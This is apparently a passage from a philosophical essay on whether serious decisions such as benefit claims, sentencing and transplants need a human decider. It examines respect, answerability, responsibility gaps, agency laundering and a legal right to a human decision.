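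Susienka concentrates on judges, doctors and citizens because they already have duties to particular people or to one another. A doctor has a duty of care to her own patients, and a judge owes justice to the defendant in front of her. If a machine takes over, the judge still has that duty but no longer fulfils it. This objection differs from the worry that nobody can fairly take the blame for a machine's error, because Susienka thinks the duty goes unfulfilled even when the machine makes no error.

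She gives two reasons for thinking that machines cannot bear the weight. Her first is that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings but have no self-consciousness or emotions and are not vulnerable as people are. Her second is that even a machine with all these traits would lack the obligations that people have to one another, just as a stranger cannot apologise for you when you hurt a friend, however sorry the stranger feels. No progress in AI would remove this second reason.

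But official duties pass from one person to another more easily than personal ones. When a judge falls ill, a colleague takes over the case and its duties to the defendant. To explain why a machine could not take them over too, Susienka must argue that judge and defendant belong to a community of people who are responsible for one another. She also objects that AI assesses a person by statistics about similar people, but Bracanović's reply that anyone who estimates a risk has to use such statistics applies here.

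### Tasioulas on judge and judged

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues that a good decision may lack something if it is reached in the wrong way. He criticises the view, which he finds common among AI scientists, that the right act is whatever best satisfies people's preferences. His "humanistic" alternative holds that there are many values we cannot rank on a single scale, that procedures matter as well as outcomes, and that taking part in decisions is valuable. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters when a hospital diagnoses cancer, but that something important would be missing if a robot judge sentenced a criminal, even if its sentences were less biased than a human's.

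The liberal-utilitarian standard also requires respect for autonomy, so his criticism of preference satisfaction does not directly challenge it. But his claim that there are many values does, because if well-being and autonomy are only two of them, a supporter of the principle has to explain why a third value could not make the decider's identity matter.

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and hurry off to the next patient. Free doctors question patients and their friends, learn from them, and prescribe nothing until they have persuaded the patient to agree. Tasioulas compares AI judges to the slave doctors. He argues mainly against the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would in principle let an AI replace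 judges once its written judgements persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as those of human judges do.

One of Tasioulas's objections is that the persuasive reasons given for a result may not be the reasons that produced it. For example, one program might reach a verdict by finding patterns in old cases while another writes the legal argument for it. This objection has force, but it does not apply to all machines, since an office can list the real reasons behind a points formula's result. It can also apply to humans, because a judge may not know her own reasons. Tasioulas sees that simpler systems might overcome the problem, so he adds two values that he thinks no machine can supply.

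He calls one of them *answerability*. A human judge can commit herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to a particular verdict as the one the law requires. A litigant who thinks the judge got it wrong can still value that she considered his case and stands behind her decision. The designers of an automated system are also answerable for it, but they answer to everyone it affects and never made a decision about him.

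The other value is *reciprocity*. A citizen reads the law and plans her life around it. If she ends up in court, the judge applies the same law because he too accepts it as a reason for acting. Both use the same capacity to understand and follow reasons, and each can see that the other does. Tasioulas finds this value both in relations between human beings and in relations between members of a political community. A country that hired a judge from abroad would presumably keep the first kind of reciprocity and lose some of the second.

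The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson similarly argue that a human judge, who could one day stand trial, is vulnerable to their own decisions in a way that an AI judge is not. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the possibility of exchanging roles serves further ends, which we might achieve in other ways with AI judges. If its purpose is to prevent cruelty, for example, strict limits on sentences might work as well. Human judges also often have little chance of being in the position of the person they judge. A male judge who rules on a pregnant woman's treatment will never be in hers.

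Tasioulas argues that how we decide matters apart from the result. He points out that people have reason to choose their own partners even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. But in this case the person deciding is the one whose life is at stake. A defendant does not decide his own sentence in either a human or an automated court, so the example is a better argument for autonomy than for human judges. Tasioulas leaves open how much weight to give answerability and reciprocity against more accurate decisions.

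### Deciding for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about war. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises their argument as saying that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. If a soldier attacks only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates their race, there is still something badly wrong with what he does. Purves and his co-authors accept that this kind of objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers.

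A caseworker who refuses a claim because he dislikes the claimant's accent is like the racist soldier, and the claimant could justly complain about him even if the refusal was correct. That complaint does not apply to the system, because the caseworker acts for a bad reason and the system has no motive. The system is more like a soldier who cannot be moved by moral reasons. Many people would not want him in the army, perhaps because they would expect him to shoot civilians as calmly as he would shoot enemy soldiers if he had the chance. It is harder to say what is wrong with his conduct if we are certain that he will never shoot civilians.

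Simpson thinks the 2015 argument is unsound. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who made it, have since acknowledged the difficulty. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which they wrote with Skerker, notes that critics have struggled to explain why it should make much difference to a combatant whether a human or a machine kills him. In the benefits office, one can also reply that legislators had reasons for setting the conditions that the system applies, so a refusal may rest on the right reasons even though the system does not have them.

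### Matched cases

We can test these claims on cases that separate having a human decider from receiving a person's attention.

A judge who has to sentence forty people before evening might look up the usual term for burglary and give a man two years without reading the report on his background. A system might also give a burglar two years, but base the sentence on everything in his report and give written reasons that answer each point his lawyer made. Susienka has no ground for preferring this judge, because he did not bear the weight of the sentence either. Her argument gives a reason to prefer only attentive humans, and overworked officials often can't be attentive. A caseworker who decides 30 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 15 minutes for each.

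In his public lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas (2023) anticipates the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He answers that we can at least hope for explanation, answerability and solidarity from human deciders, but cannot sensibly hope for them from AI. That hope is a good reason to give judges fewer cases, so that they have time to provide these things, but it doesn't help a man sentenced to two years by a judge who hadn't read his report. It may even make the judge worse than an AI system, because the man can take a person's indifference as an insult.

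Suppose officials give proper attention in a share *p* of cases, and that this is worth *r* to the claimant. In the other cases their neglect does harm *i*, which a machine's lack of interest does not. On average, having a human decide is then worth

> *pr* − (1 − *p*)*i*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *i*/(*r* + *i*). If neglect does as much harm as attention does good, officials must be attentive more than half the time. On the earlier figures, a human decision had to be worth more than 120 dollars to the average claimant to make up for the caseworkers' extra errors. If they are attentive in 60 per cent of cases, their attention would have to be worth more than 600 dollars each time. But if neglect by a person is no worse than a decision by a machine, 200 dollars would be enough.

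The reply about overwork does not refute Susienka's premises. Even if we owe people an attentive human decider, appointing a human does not ensure that they get one.

In another case, two patients need the same organ equally urgently and the hospital draws lots. Nobody considers what losing will mean for one patient and then chooses that patient to lose. Yet the draw can be respectful because the hospital refuses to rank their lives. Susienka can answer that a lottery is respectful only when nothing else distinguishes the patients. A judge who tossed a coin between prison and release would insult the defendant, even if the result happened to be right, because there were facts to consider. This answer is better than saying that the doctors bore the weight when they decided to draw lots, since the benefits office could say the same about its decision to adopt the system. Together, the cases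 suggest that respect requires a decision to depend on the relevant facts, but they do not settle whether a conscious being has to consider those facts.

Suppose a state pension starts at 67, and an official refuses a man of 66 without asking how he will live until his birthday. He may have no other income, so the stakes are high, but it would be strange to say that the official wrongs him by not dwelling on his situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws and institutions can express respect for persons, as a ban on torture does, or disrespect, as slavery does. If the legislators set the pension age fairly for everyone, they gave the man's standing its proper weight. He then has recognition respect in Darwall's sense, although nobody has taken on the decision to refuse him in particular. This is the best counterexample to the premise that, when the stakes are high,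 recognition respect always requires somebody to take on the decision about the particular person.

An impersonal decision may even protect people. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a slave is unfree even under a kind master, because the slave's treatment depends on the master's will. Pettit says that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an official with discretion has a little of the master's power. A claimant may feel that she has to smile at a caseworker or look suitably pitiful, but with an automated system there is no one whose mood matters or who expects deference. They add three conditions: the people's representatives should control how the system is used, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and those decisions should depend only on factors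 that everyone can accept.

Sparks and Jayaram admit that many people would still feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, and they suggest that relationships with those in power may be valuable in themselves. The pension example also has limits, because a rule that gave every burglar two years would ignore relevant facts, such as whether he threatened anyone. But this objection is to a crude rule, and a more sensitive system could take those facts into account.

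One party can also make a decision and another communicate it. Suppose a hospital's computer program determines that a woman will not receive a transplant. Her doctor, who has studied the case and understands and agrees with the result, sits down with her, explains it and answers her questions. Similarly, when an army sends an officer to tell parents that their son has died, the officer has not made any decision, but the visit shows respect that a text message would not.

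Susienka objects that someone who merely reports an AI's output does not bear moral responsibility for it. That seems right for a clerk who reads out what is on the screen. But she also says that a human must endorse the judgement for the particular person it concerns, and a doctor can do that without having worked it out herself. So even if a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for its decision, a human may still do so.

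The doctor's endorsement may not mean much if she cannot change the result. But if she can, she becomes the decider and may make a good system's results worse. The hospital could instead let her send any result she disagrees with for review. She could then honestly tell the patient either that she thinks the decision is right or that she has challenged it. The doctor still would not have made the decision, so someone who values Tasioulas's direct answerability will think the patient lacks something. But the patient would have a person who had taken her case seriously and was prepared to act on it.

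Ben would rather tell a computer about his incontinence than a caseworker. Susienka thinks that recognition requires being seen by another person, which is what Ben wants to avoid. If respect means giving his standing as a person its proper weight, it surely includes letting him decide who learns about his body. But Susienka does not want to stop people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, perhaps because human officials have treated them with prejudice.

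Even with this concession, her view can differ from the claim that people should be able to choose their decider. We might owe people a human decision unless they waive it, just as you owe an apology to someone you have hurt until she tells you not to bother. Susienka could then say that the office owed Carl a human decision because he never waived it, even though he didn't care who decided his claim.

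### The dignity of those who stop deciding

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over high-stakes decisions damage their own dignity, because they exercise less judgement and stop feeling responsible for their society. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy needs every mature person to help form the values by which people live together, and that it breaks down when people feel their contribution makes no difference. When people have to apply a law to someone in front of them, they keep asking whether it is a good law. Before the American Civil War, some people refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, but a system that applied the Act flawlessly would have sent back everyone it identified.

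This is a strong reason to keep humans involved in enforcing laws that may be unjust. But it is mostly a derivative reason, because it concerns what happens when people lose the skill or opportunity to object, and the principle can account for the harm to well-being and autonomy. Few citizens decide benefit claims now. Citizens take responsibility for the benefit mainly by voting and arguing about who should receive it, and they could still do so if the office used the system. Dewey's ideal fits juries much better, because ordinary citizens do the judging there.

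Some of Susienka's concern does not depend on effects. We might think less of a health minister who could not face choosing which patients to treat and so let a program choose, even if the patients did just as well. But her fault would lie in her motive. A minister who used the same program because it saved more lives would not be avoiding her responsibility, if she was willing to defend the choice to the patients who were not chosen.

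### Whether the loss is one of well-being or autonomy

A defender of the principle may reply that any harm people suffer from being judged by a machine is a loss of well-being or autonomy. This is often true. A patient may feel abandoned when she learns of a refusal from a screen, and a defendant may have no chance to explain himself. Both losses count under the standard, so neither is evidence against the principle.

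A case without these effects can show whether there is any other loss. Suppose an appeal court decides appeals on paper and is also testing an AI system. A clerk accidentally sends a prisoner the system's draft decision before any judge has read his appeal. The result and the reasons are exactly what a judge would have given. Nobody ever notices, and nobody has tried to deceive him. If Susienka is right, the court has still failed to give the prisoner something it owed him.

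He feels no worse, and he may never have wanted a judge to decide. But if some things are good for us whether or not we want them, recognition by other people might be one of them. Similarly, a man whose friends secretly despise him lacks real friendship even if he never finds out.

This view of well-being lets the defender count the loss, but it also implies that every high-stakes decision made by a machine involves a loss of well-being merely because a machine made it. The defender could then never use the principle to show that replacing a human with a machine in such decisions was morally indifferent. To use it that way, the defender has to deny that the prisoner lost anything.

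The appeal to autonomy runs into the same problem. Tasioulas bases answerability and reciprocity on respect for *rational autonomy*, the capacity to step back from one's desires, weigh reasons and act on them. This respect goes beyond what the autonomy condition already requires, because the prisoner can govern his life just as well after reading the system's draft as he could have after reading a judge's. The prisoner lacks acknowledgement of his autonomy by someone who shares the capacity. If the condition demands that acknowledgement, only an autonomous decider can satisfy it, and we have made the type of decider part of the standard, as we would have done by making collective self-rule part of autonomy.

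The German philosopher Fichte offers a possible link between acknowledgement and autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we become conscious of our own freedom only when another free subject addresses us. This might be a reason not to let machines alone raise a child. But an adult whom other people have addressed all her life still knows she is free when a computer decides her benefit claim.

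In the benefits office, it is quite plausible that nothing further is lost. The decision establishes whether a claimant meets certain conditions. If the answer is correct, the reasons are true and she can challenge them, it is hard to name anything else the office owes her, apart from kindness when it tells her. Most medical diagnoses are similar, as Tasioulas's own example suggests.

A criminal sentence is different because it condemns the offender as well as restricting his freedom. In his lecture, Tasioulas argues that punishing people treats them as responsible for what they did, and suggests that the fullest respect requires a sentencer who can also take responsibility for condemning them. He adds that a merciful sentence has a different significance when a machine passes it, because a machine cannot feel that it might have ended up in the offender's place. Condemnation and mercy resemble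 apologies in this way, since a machine can print the words "we are sorry", but they are an apology only if some person or organisation takes responsibility for them.

If a machine alone sentenced a burglar, the state would lock him up for the right length of time, but probably no one would have condemned what he did. The lack of condemnation need not affect his well-being or autonomy, and caring about it is not prejudice. The principle therefore seems false for decisions of this kind, unless its defender can show that condemnation is valuable only for its effects.

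Even here, a judge could find the burglar guilty and tell him why his conduct was wrong, while a program calculated the term. But a court also uses the length of a sentence to express how serious the crime was, so the judge would have to be ready to defend the program's figure as her own.

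## Whether someone must be responsible for the decision

A judge who adopts a program's sentence as her own gives the offender someone to hold responsible if the sentence is wrong. Many people think that every serious decision needs such a person, and that machines should therefore not make serious decisions. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that reasons this way. It warns that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. In full, the argument is:

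1. If a decision seriously affects someone, there must be somebody whom we can hold responsible for it.
2. We can hold only moral agents responsible.
3. Algorithms are not moral agents.
4. Therefore, a moral agent must make the decision.

A *moral agent* is a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them, as most adults can but cats cannot. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because someone can be responsible for a decision they did not make.

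Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, argues that computers may make *derivative* decisions, which apply a rule that someone else made, if some person is willing to take responsibility for them. She would never let computers make *original* decisions, such as making the rule. In her example, a young woman with chest pain arrives at a hospital, where a nurse sorts patients by urgency. The hospital's guidelines treat women of her age as unlikely to have heart problems, so he puts her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. The nurse's decision was derivative, while writing the guidelines was an original one. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who followed them correctly.

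A points formula that applies the legal conditions for a disability benefit makes only derivative decisions. A machine-learning model that learns from old files which facts should count is harder to classify, since it partly makes its own rules. But somebody chose the files, tested the model and decided its error rate was acceptable. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that public agencies and private firms should count as agents of the public because they control choices like these, while outsiders usually see only the results. On that view, the benefits office is responsible for what its system does to claimants, even though no caseworker decides their claims.

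### The responsibility gap

There may still be cases, called *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn create such cases. He assumes that a person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. With ordinary products, we can usually find someone who meets these conditions. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because you had no reason to expect that.

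A robot dog that learns to walk from experience might find that galloping saves its battery, gallop through the flat and injure a child. The parents could not have expected this, and no programmer told the robot to gallop. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Human supervision is not always possible either. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, where requiring one to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

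Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. If someone cannot control an action, they are not responsible for it or its consequences.
2. Manufacturers, programmers and operators cannot control the actions of autonomous machines.
3. Therefore, they are not responsible for those actions or their consequences.

The argument does not apply to a fixed points formula, because its programmer can inspect and change every rule. Even for a learning system, the argument is weaker than it looks. The benefits office can predict that the system will wrongly reject about 18 in every 1,000 claims, though not which ones, and it controls whether to use the system. Similarly, a drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a dangerous reaction without knowing which one. It is still responsible for selling the drug, even if selling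 it is justified.

Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help us assign responsibility. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without proper warnings, but regards that as a separate issue. That issue may matter most to a claimant, because the choice to use the system exposed her to the risk.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, similarly argue that we should ask whether the manufacturer tested the robot around small children before selling it, and not just who made it gallop. They leave open whether any responsibility gaps are genuine. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

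Having many responsible people can be a problem. Berber points out that a doctor can say she relied on a system better than her own judgement, the engineers can say they did their best, and the legislators can say the alternative was worse. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands". Berber expects that everyone will distance themselves from the machine's decisions. That may well happen, but people can be responsible without feeling responsible, and before switching the system on, an office can name the person in charge of testing it.

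Another reply is that someone can close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) rejects this proposal and argues that people can instead make themselves *answerable* for such harm, even after it has happened. This seems more plausible, because we cannot become guilty just by agreeing to be. A manager who signs a statement accepting blame for every error may owe claimants an answer, but she has done nothing wrong when an error occurs that she could not have prevented.

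We might also tolerate some gaps in responsibility. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that we can tolerate them in war if the technology's benefits are great enough, while Christian List thinks we should accept new kinds of AI only if we can fill the gaps they create. Human deciders leave gaps too, because some of their errors are honest mistakes. Suppose that half of the caseworkers' 30 wrongful rejections are due to carelessness and half are honest mistakes, and that nobody is to blame for any of the system's 18. Switching to the system would then add three blameless errors and remove 15 blameworthy ones. It would be strange to keep the caseworkers so that more of the wrongly rejected claimants had somebody to blame.

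Alrawashdeh could answer that blame helps victims. It can be empowering to confront a wrongdoer and say "you have wronged me", and a computer cannot wrong anybody. But the claimant can confront the official who chose a bad system. If the official chose well, an unlucky claimant may have suffered a misfortune rather than a wrong, as she would have if a careful caseworker had made an honest mistake.

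### One rejected claim

The word "responsible" covers at least three things that don't always occur together. *Blame* is a response to someone's fault. *Liability* is an obligation to bear the cost of a harm, whether or not one was at fault. The third is a *duty to explain and repair*, which can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

Suppose the system wrongly rejects Dina, who has epilepsy. She wins her appeal after four months, but in that time she goes without $4,000 and has to borrow money for rent.

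Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the office did before it rejected Dina. If it tested the system carefully and had no sign of a problem with epilepsy, perhaps nobody is. If the tests showed that the system often misjudged people like her, and a manager used it on them anyway to save time, he is to blame. He never saw her file, but he had the control and knowledge that Matthias requires for responsibility.

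Liability is simpler, because the office owes Dina the missing 4,000 dollars, and perhaps the interest on her loan, even if no one was at fault. In an example that Rubel and colleagues borrow from H. L. A. Hart, a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of negligence, but his employer has to pay for the loss. Goetze mentions a proposal by the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum that software developers should likewise be liable for the harm their products do even if they did nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials can be. If the office and its contractor agree in advance who will pay, Dina won't have to wait while they argue about it.

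Paying Dina will not by itself explain what went wrong or prevent it from happening again. Goetze compares the people who build and use a system with parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise, explain, and do something about the child's behaviour, even if we don't blame them. The office should likewise tell Dina why the system rejected her, apologise, and check whether it misjudged other claimants with epilepsy. The office has less excuse than the parents, since it chose its system and can switch it off. Goetze also says that if nobody can explain a system's decisions, its users should replace it.

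These responsibilities require, at least for now, somebody who can answer Dina's questions and correct the mistake, but they don't require a human to have decided her claim. Sætra's human council that supervises the machines might do some of this. The only thing Dina certainly lacks is a decider she could blame for misjudging her case, and a careful caseworker might not have deserved blame either.

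### Moral zombies

So the argument fails as it stands, whether or not algorithms can be moral agents. If they can, it also fails because a machine could be the moral agent that the conclusion requires.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that they can't be. In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically just like us and behaves just as we do but has no experiences. A moral zombie might save a drowning child or betray a friend, but would feel neither joy nor guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such creatures in some of what they do. Her argument is roughly:

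1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that cares about something can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can care about something.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

If a robot offers to carry your heavy shopping, Véliz says that your aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is following an instruction and has no wish to help or idea what an ache feels like. She also thinks that instructions can only approximate morality. A robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. We could add an exception for vaccines, but there would always be cases we hadn't thought of. Greater intelligence might not help. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still lack remorse and sympathy, which Véliz thinks leaves them unable to appreciate morality.

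Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Language models now change their answers in response to arguments, and sometimes refuse tasks on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that they merely act as if persuaded. But then their behaviour no longer supports her view, which has to rest on the claims that algorithms feel nothing and that moral agency requires feeling. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that algorithms do feel.

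The second claim is easy to overstate, because a moral agent may need some feelings but not the same ones as the people it affects. Véliz writes that we must know pain from experience to understand what it means to inflict it. Yet some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we would surely blame one of them for breaking somebody's arm on purpose. She can answer that such a person has known fear and grief and can understand pain through them, just as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

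Fleig-Goldstein (2026) takes the opposite side in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, which may be ethical, rational or merely conventional. Such commitment requires what he calls a *meta-reflective capacity*, which is roughly the ability to keep pursuing a goal as well as limited resources allow by changing one's own approach when one should. He considers this capacity both necessary and sufficient for commitment, so on his view a system would not also need feelings. He thinks experiments could show whether a system has this capacity.

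For example, a benefits system might detect that its usual questions miss people whose symptoms come and go, as in epilepsy, and spend more time on their claims. If it did this reliably in new situations, it would be odd to say it was only following an instruction about epilepsy. We could ask it to justify a refusal, and its answer might change what it did next. If being accountable means being open to such demands, it doesn't seem to require feelings.

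But a system could be committed to a norm in this sense without caring whether anyone gets hurt. When someone wrongs Dina, part of what she wants is for them to be sorry. Fleig-Goldstein's argument is therefore more convincing about the duty to explain and repair than about blame. It also cannot show that a machine can pay compensation, which depends on whether the law lets it own anything.

Véliz's practical worry about calling machines moral agents is that the people who built and used them might escape responsibility, while locking a robot in a cell would be only for show. This is a good reason to keep demanding answers from those people, but it doesn't show that the machine is not an agent. A manager who trained a caseworker poorly is still responsible for that when the caseworker treats claimants badly. An office could likewise remain responsible for a machine even if the machine were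 accountable too.

### Agency laundering

Organisations can use machines to avoid responsibility without believing that the machines are moral agents. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. He appoints a committee that he knows will abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

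On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. it gives another person, process or system a causal role in that area;
3. it presents what that person, process or system does as neutral, reliable or the like;
4. it thereby obscures how much its own choices contributed to the results;
5. as a result, it fails to account adequately for things for which it is responsible.

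They argue that Houston's school district did this with the teacher scores whose clerical errors it refused to correct. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, let the scores influence whom it fired, and defended them as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But, as in Washington, pupils' progress was a poor guide to how well a teacher taught. The district told teachers they were losing their jobs because they were ineffective, which was probably often untrue. When teachers wanted to know why it had relied on such a measure, the district told them about their scores instead.

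The benefits office could do the same. Suppose a minister wants to save money and has the office set its system to refuse every doubtful claim, so that wrongful rejections rise from 18 to 60. If the letters say only that "an objective assessment" found the claimant ineligible, they hide the minister's choice. If he had announced the policy in parliament and given the expected number of wrongful rejections, it would have been just as harsh, but he would not have laundered his responsibility, because claimants would have known whom to criticise and for what.

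A manufacturer can also launder its agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. If the makers of the robot dog say nobody could have anticipated the injury because machine learning is opaque, they draw attention away from their decision to sell a heavy, unpredictable toy to families with small children.

Using an algorithm need not obscure who is responsible for a decision. When Eric Loomis challenged his sentence, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may not rely on COMPAS risk scores alone and must have independent factors to support any use of them. Rubel and his colleagues think this ruling kept responsibility with the sentencing judge, although they admit that a judge might invent reasons to fit a score. They still think Loomis was wronged because the tool was secret, so an organisation can keep responsibility clear and still treat someone badly in other ways.

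Whether something counts as laundering depends mostly on the last condition of the definition, and people will disagree about what an adequate account is. Rubel and his colleagues also leave it unclear how far laundering has to be intentional. But their examples show why requiring human deciders would not prevent laundering, since a committee or a group of obedient caseworkers can be used for it as well as software can.

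### Answering for reasons one cannot examine

An organisation can also shift responsibility down to an official who had little control over the result. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Wagner similarly describes people who have responsibility but little agency, because they lack the time, training or experience to correct a system's decisions.

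A caseworker who has to sign Dina's refusal might see only a score of 41 out of 100, with no reasons. If she signs, she becomes the person who refused Dina, without knowing why. If she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong, the mistake will look like hers alone. Berber notes that fear of this may lead people to accept recommendations they disagree with. Making the caseworker responsible could therefore remove the independent judgement that was supposed to justify involving her.

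Better explanations may not be enough to solve this. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the reasons for a decision by one of the most advanced AI systems, if they exist at all, are in patterns of activity inside the model that humans cannot yet interpret. Agencies have traditionally recorded the information and alternatives they considered, along with their reasons, so that courts and the public could check them. The paper argues that AI requires a new kind of record and investment in auditing and verification. Until such records exist, an official who signs off on the system's results is vouching for reasons that no one has seen.

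It would be unfair, under Matthias's conditions, to blame her for the reasoning. She could fairly answer for things she can check, such as whether Dina's medical file is complete. The managers should answer for the choice of system and its known weaknesses, and they need enough information from the contractor to do so. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI should support officials' moral agency without transferring it to other organisations, and that everyone who exercises such agency in a bureaucracy must be answerable to elected officials. A contractor that keeps its model secret from the office would make both requirements difficult to meet.

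### Less evil or more moral agency

Suppose an office solves all these problems, and machines decide better than people in most serious matters. Berber thinks we would then have to choose between reducing evil in the world by letting the machines decide and remaining moral agents by deciding for ourselves. People who merely accept a machine's results no longer weigh the reasons for and against them. Danaher fears they could become mere *moral patients*, beings who can be helped or harmed but who seldom act morally themselves. Berber adds that many would welcome this, since hard moral decisions bring stress, guilt and the risk of blame.

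Berber compares the dilemma with the old theological problem of why evil exists if God is perfectly good and all-powerful. One answer, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga defended, is that God allows evil because preventing it would deny people free will, which is worth more. If that is right, perhaps we too should keep our role as moral agents, even if giving it up would reduce evil.

The comparison makes the choice seem starker than it is. Berber acknowledges that people who let machines decide still have free will and can change their minds. We also already give up some decisions to get better ones. A theft victim has to let a court punish the thief, and most people regard this as an achievement of civilisation. She remains a moral agent, who may have to decide whether to report a hungry thief. Berber suggests treating each use of automation separately. We might accept it where it saves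 hundreds of lives but not where it only increases profits. In Berber's view, we lack a principled way to weigh the loss of agency against the benefits.

The liberal-utilitarian standard partly answers this, because the loss counts under it when it affects someone's well-being or autonomy. Deciding fairly between people may be a valuable part of a caseworker's life, but it is unlikely to be valuable enough to justify the caseworkers' extra errors. On the earlier figures, the twelve extra wrongful rejections do $120,000 of harm. At 30 claims a day, 1,000 claims give one caseworker about 33 days of moral practice, so each day would have to be worth about $3,600 to offset that harm.

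The loss of skill matters more because of its effects on other people. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, even though experts would do better, because future patients will need surgeons. The benefits office will also need people who can recognise an unjust refusal when the system fails or a case arises that nobody foresaw. But staff could practise on old files, or decide current claims without their decisions taking effect, so that no claimant goes without rent money for the sake of staff training.

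If moral agency is valuable even when it benefits nobody, the principle of conditional agential relevance is incomplete, because the standard cannot count that value. But such a value probably could not justify much suffering. Ending a famine deprives people of opportunities to be generous, and hardly anyone would consider that a reason to let the famine continue.

If machines made nearly every serious moral decision, including those within families and friendships, people would rarely have to work out what they owed one another. They might then lose the ability to examine their own values, and with it much of their capacity to live by them. That would be a loss of autonomy, which the standard counts, though no single decision to automate a benefit claim would cause it.

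## The right to a human decision

There may be a moral reason to have a human decide even if nobody should have a legal right to a human decision. Similarly, we ought to visit a friend who is ill, but few people would want a court to order the visit. A legal right would let a benefits claimant insist on a caseworker even when the benefits office would rather spend the money on shortening waiting times. Defenders of the right have to show that it is worth what other people would give up for it, and that a court could tell whether the office had complied.

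The phrase "right to a human decision" can mean several things. Suppose the system refuses the claim of Dina, who has epilepsy. She might have any of these rights:

| Right | What Dina could demand | Needs a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Human first decision | That a caseworker decide her claim before any refusal takes effect | Yes |
| Human review | That a caseworker reconsider the refusal | Yes |
| Contest | That the office reconsider the refusal in the light of what she tells it | No |
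| Explanation | That the office tell her why it refused her | No |

A person who contests a decision might not have it reviewed by a human. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, notes that the reviewer of a human decision is always human, but AI could also review decisions.

*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, finds that authorities governing most of the world's population have endorsed a right of this kind. They include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Many did so in ethics guidelines, which people usually cannot enforce in court. The paper divides the proposals into a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude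 machines from certain decisions. Excluding machines would take a choice away from Ben, who would rather not discuss his incontinence with a caseworker. The paper argues that governments should solve several practical problems before they put the right into effect. One is that it is not always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision, and this will become harder to tell as the two increasingly decide together.

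### European law in December 2026

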